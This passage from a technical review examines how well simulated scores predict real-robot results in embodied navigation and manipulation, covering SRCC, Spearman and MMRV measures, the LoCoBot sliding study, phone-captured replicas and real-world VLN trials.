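SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents. A value of 1 means the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means the simulated score is a poor predictor of the real one.

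They began with the settings of Habitat's 2019 contest, adapted to the LoCoBot's size, camera and larger turns. SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success rate. Nearly every agent succeeded in almost all simulated episodes, but their success rates on real robots varied widely.

They then tested eleven levels of motion noise, from zero to full, with sliding on and with sliding off. SRCC was highest with sliding off and no noise, at 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. The contest settings already had no motion noise, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. The table gives each agent's SPL. The Gibson correlations in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

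| Sensor and training | Real robot | Replica, sliding | Replica, blocking | Gibson, sliding | Gibson, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, half noise, blocking | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Depth, full noise, blocking | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Depth, no noise, sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Estimated depth, half noise, blocking | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
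| Estimated depth, full noise, blocking | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Estimated depth, no noise, sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Colour, half noise, blocking | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Colour, full noise, blocking | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Colour, no noise, sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with the real robot | – | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

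Nine agents form 36 pairs. The simulator's SPL scores put nine of these pairs in the wrong order with sliding and five with blocking.

Adding simulated motion noise made the simulator less predictive of real performance, even though real LoCoBots do move inaccurately. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model, which comes from PyRobot, doesn't match the robot's real errors. RobustNav's motion-noise test also takes its noise model from PyRobot, so the performance losses it measures may differ from those that real motion errors would cause.

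Noise may still be useful in training. On the real robot, the agent trained with full noise beat the one trained with half noise for each type of sensor, by 0.11 to 0.15 SPL. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the difference.

### Nine agents in one room

A correlation over nine agents is imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.90 for the SRCC of 0.603 and 0.50 to 0.97 for the SRCC of 0.875. Even these intervals assume independent agents, but the agents shared a design and a training method. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best settings on the same agents and room for which they report the final SRCC, without a check in a second room, so 0.875 is probably somewhat too high.

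The room was unusually simple. The team used boxes because both the laser and the camera could detect them easily, whereas a table or chair has only thin legs at the laser's height. Scan quality also mattered, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the 3D model lowered SRCC by 23%.

A more serious limit is that the high SRCC comes from a replica of the test room, while a benchmark uses other buildings. In the table, Gibson scores correlate with the real results at 0.74 with sliding and only 0.24 with blocking. With nine agents, this difference could be chance, and a room full of boxes is a poor standard for judging tests in furnished homes. But the data give no evidence that turning off sliding made Gibson scores a better guide to this robot's performance. They support the narrower conclusion that sliding distorts the comparison when the simulated and real rooms match.

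### Rooms captured with a phone

In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) made replicas much more easily, by filming rooms at a university with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each. From the film they built a Gaussian splat, a scene model made of many small coloured blobs, and turned it into a surface model that Habitat can load. They also tested surface models made with Polycam, a commercial scanning app. For both kinds of model, they report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulation and reality.

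*EmbodiedSplat* tested image-goal navigation in a lounge with a wheeled Stretch robot. Two agents had trained in general collections of buildings, one in HM3D and the other in HSSD, which is synthetic. Each agent also had two versions fine-tuned on the lounge, one for each kind of surface model. The paper's project page gives the real robot's success rates over ten pairs of start and goal.

| Original training | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, Polycam | Fine-tuned, Gaussian splat |
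|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| HSSD | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The comparison covers only six agents in one room, and a difference of 10 points is a single episode. For six independent agents, a measured correlation of 0.87 is compatible with a true value anywhere between 0.20 and 0.99. Episodes could also last 1,000 steps in simulation but only 100 on the robot, so an agent that got lost had much more time to recover in simulation.

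Simulated success rates can also differ from real ones even when the two are highly correlated. According to the supplement to *EmbodiedSplat*, the HM3D agent without fine-tuning succeeded in 74 of 100 simulated episodes in the Polycam lounge and 55 of 100 in the Gaussian-splat lounge. On the real robot, it succeeded in five of ten episodes.

The correlation can also depend on the choice of agents. The supplement describes other agents, trained only in a single reconstructed room, that reached 74% in the simulated lounge but failed to match this in reality. It attributes the failure to lighting, sensor noise and inaccurate movement, although the main paper calls the real performance of such agents "reasonable". A simulator may therefore predict real performance well for agents with broad training but badly for agents that could have learned its peculiarities.

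*Wanderland*, which captures urban scenes with several sensors, argues that Gaussian splats made from video alone still have visual and geometric errors too large for benchmarking.

### Two VLN systems in ten real places

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) covers more varied places but has no simulated replicas of them. It compares published benchmark scores with results on a wheeled robot in laboratories, lounges, libraries, cafés, homes and a garden. Two systems each ran ten tasks in each of ten places, with one attempt per task.

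CLASH chooses waypoints from panoramic images, and a separate program drives the robot there using a map built from laser readings. JanusVLN chooses each small movement directly from a single forward camera. A collision ended the episode. The table's result for step-by-step instructions is calculated from the other success rates.

| Result | CLASH | JanusVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation, published | 66% | 61% |
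| Success on the robot, 100 episodes | 51% | 22% |
| of which 70 with step-by-step instructions | 63% | 21% |
| of which 20 with a goal to infer | 35% | 25% |
| of which 10 with backtracking | 0% | 20% |
| Oracle success on the robot | 67% | 27% |
| Episodes with a collision on the robot | 7% | 51% |

The benchmark ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated the gap between them, which was 5 points in simulation and 29 on real robots. Sampling error alone can't explain the change, since the 95% interval for the gap on real robots runs from about 16 to 42 points. An SRCC computed from only two systems isn't meaningful, because a straight line always passes through two points.

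Much of CLASH's apparent drop in success from simulation to the real robot came from the instructions. The real test included commands such as "I'm feeling tired", from which the robot had to infer that it should go to the bed. On ordinary step-by-step instructions, CLASH succeeded about as often as in simulation. JanusVLN did no better on the step-by-step instructions than on the others.

Most of JanusVLN's loss seems to be due to collisions. If every collision counts as a failure, it succeeded in 22 of the 49 episodes without one, or 45%, compared with 55% for CLASH. Episodes without collisions may have been easier, so this only roughly separates collisions from other problems. In He and colleagues' simulator study, JanusVLN's success rate fell to 24.80% once walls blocked the robot, close to its 22% on the real robot. The episodes and collision rules differed, so the match may be a coincidence,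 but both results suggest that the score with sliding greatly overstated what the agent could do.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a comparison of two designs, since CLASH also had panoramic vision, a laser scanner and a map. In two of the ten places, CLASH hit steps that were lower than the laser's scanning plane, a fault that no camera corruption reproduces.

Human judges also applied a stricter success rule that required the robot to stop within 3 m of the goal and in a place that satisfied the instruction. A robot told to leave a room fails this rule if it stops just inside the door. Success fell from 51% to 37% for CLASH and from 22% to 17% for JanusVLN.

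### Measuring agreement when agents score alike

Pearson correlation depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose a simulator gives every agent's true real-world success rate, and researchers then run each agent in 100 real episodes, with a standard error of 5 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across agents, the expected correlation is about 15/√(15² + 5²), or 0.95. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, the expected correlation falls to about 3/√(3² + 5²), or 0.51, even though the simulator is just as accurate. One very weak agent can also produce a high correlation when the simulator doesn't rank the others correctly.

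More trials reduce the noise in simulated results. *RoboWorld* (2026) tests eight robot-arm programs using a neural network that generates the camera images, and the correlation between its results and a real-world leaderboard rose with the number of trials.

Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. It measures whether the order is right, regardless of the gaps between scores. For the SPL results of Kadian and colleagues, it is about 0.7 with sliding and 0.9 without. However, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by the same amount whether they are one point apart or 30.

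Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) takes these distances into account. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot arms, gives the definition. For each agent i, find every agent j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real scores:

Vᵢ = max |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all wrongly ordered j, or 0 if there are none

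MMRV = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ

Here R is the real score and N is the number of agents. A lower MMRV is better, and 0 means that the simulator orders every pair correctly. In Kadian and colleagues' laboratory, the estimated-depth and colour agents trained with half noise scored 0.53 and 0.33 on the robot. The replica with sliding gave them 0.37 and 0.50, reversing their order, so each has a violation of 0.20. Averaged over all nine agents, MMRV is about 0.11 with sliding and 0.04 with blocking. The five remaining reversals are mostly between agents that performed similarly on the robot, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference to performance.

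MMRV can be low simply because the agents' real scores are close together. If all real scores lie within 3 percentage points of each other, MMRV can't exceed 0.03, even for a simulator that ranks the agents at random. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports both MMRV and Pearson correlation because they measure different things. Papers should report the range of real scores alongside both.

None of these measures shows whether the simulated scores are accurate. In *DREAM* (2026), a test of three robot-arm programs on two tasks, simulated success was 7 to 14 points lower than real success in five of six cases, yet MMRV was 0 and the Pearson correlation was at least 0.98. Such a simulator is suitable for choosing a program but not for deciding whether it meets a required success rate. With only three programs, however, a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

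*H2RBench* (2026) pools results for four methods on each of four tasks into 16 points, because rank measures over four methods were unstable. But if one task is easy both in simulation and on real robots and another is hard in both, pooling can raise the correlation even when the simulator misranks the methods within each task.

High correlations also don't carry over from one kind of task to another. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) offers a benchmark that includes navigation, but its correlation of 0.96 is for a robot arm picking up objects.

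### Does a simulated drop predict a real one?

All the correlations so far use scores from a single condition. Robustness is measured by the difference in scores between two conditions, and a simulator can rank agents correctly in both conditions but still rank their robustness in reverse. The following success rates are invented.

| Agent | Simulation, clean to blurred | Retention | Real robot, clean to blurred | Retention |
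|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 to 60 | 75% | 70 to 66 | 94% |
| B | 60 to 50 | 83% | 50 to 40 | 80% |
| C | 40 to 36 | 90% | 30 to 10 | 33% |

The Pearson correlation between simulation and reality is 1.00 for the clean scores and rounds to 1.00 for the blurred ones. But C is the most robust agent in simulation and the least robust on the real robot. To validate a robustness benchmark, researchers have to compare the simulated drops or retentions with the real ones.

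NavTrust included a small test on a real robot. Jiang and colleagues ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a RealMan robot in one robotics laboratory and counted the steps each agent needed to reach the goal.

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25 | 25 |
| Low light with noise | failed | 50 |
| Black-outs | failed | 52 |
| Masked words in the instruction | 41 | failed |
| Instruction in a professional style | 55 | failed |

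Training on corrupted images reduced the number of steps ETPNav took from 50 to 42 in low light and from 52 to 46 with black-outs. When a language model first rewrote the professional instruction, Uni-NaVid took 33 steps instead of 55, and ETPNav reached the goal in 49. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the trends from simulation transfer to the real world.

The pattern agrees with their simulated results, in which ETPNav coped better with bad camera images and Uni-NaVid coped better with altered instructions. If chance decided which agent did better in each of the four conditions, all four would match the simulation one time in sixteen. But the two camera faults probably both favour ETPNav because of its depth sensor, so they are hardly independent evidence.

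The trial can't show how large the drops are, because each entry appears to come from a single run. By the Wilson formula, one failure in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of up to 79%, and one success with a rate as low as 21%. The difference between 50 and 42 steps could easily come from one wrong turn. Step counts also can't be compared directly with the simulator's success rates and SPL. The trial didn't include depth faults, which caused the largest drops in simulation.

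The paper's account of the trial also leaves unclear whether the team dimmed the lights or darkened the camera images in software. If the team used software, the trial tested whether a real robot reacts to simulated darkness as a simulated robot does, but not whether simulated darkness resembles a dark room.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* uses a design navigation researchers could copy. It compares five robot-arm programs on nine tasks in three simulators and on a real arm, with matching disturbances in each. For each program, it rescales the losses so that the least harmful disturbance gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. The table gives the averages.

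| Disturbance | Real arm | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed images or lighting | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Moved objects | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | not tested |

Only REALM ranks the four disturbances by harm in the same order as tests on the real arm. Someone relying on VLA-Arena would work on moved objects first, although unfamiliar objects did more harm on the real arm.

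A simulator can also predict real results under one disturbance but not under another. In VLA-Arena, the Spearman correlation between the programs' simulated and real rankings was 1.0 with reworded instructions and 0.0 with changed images. These values are imprecise, since a random order of five programs reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine, but they are still a reason to check each disturbance separately.

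That study included 1,115 runs on real robots. Kadian and colleagues needed six minutes to run one short route, so at that rate a navigation study with the same number of runs would occupy a robot for about 112 hours.
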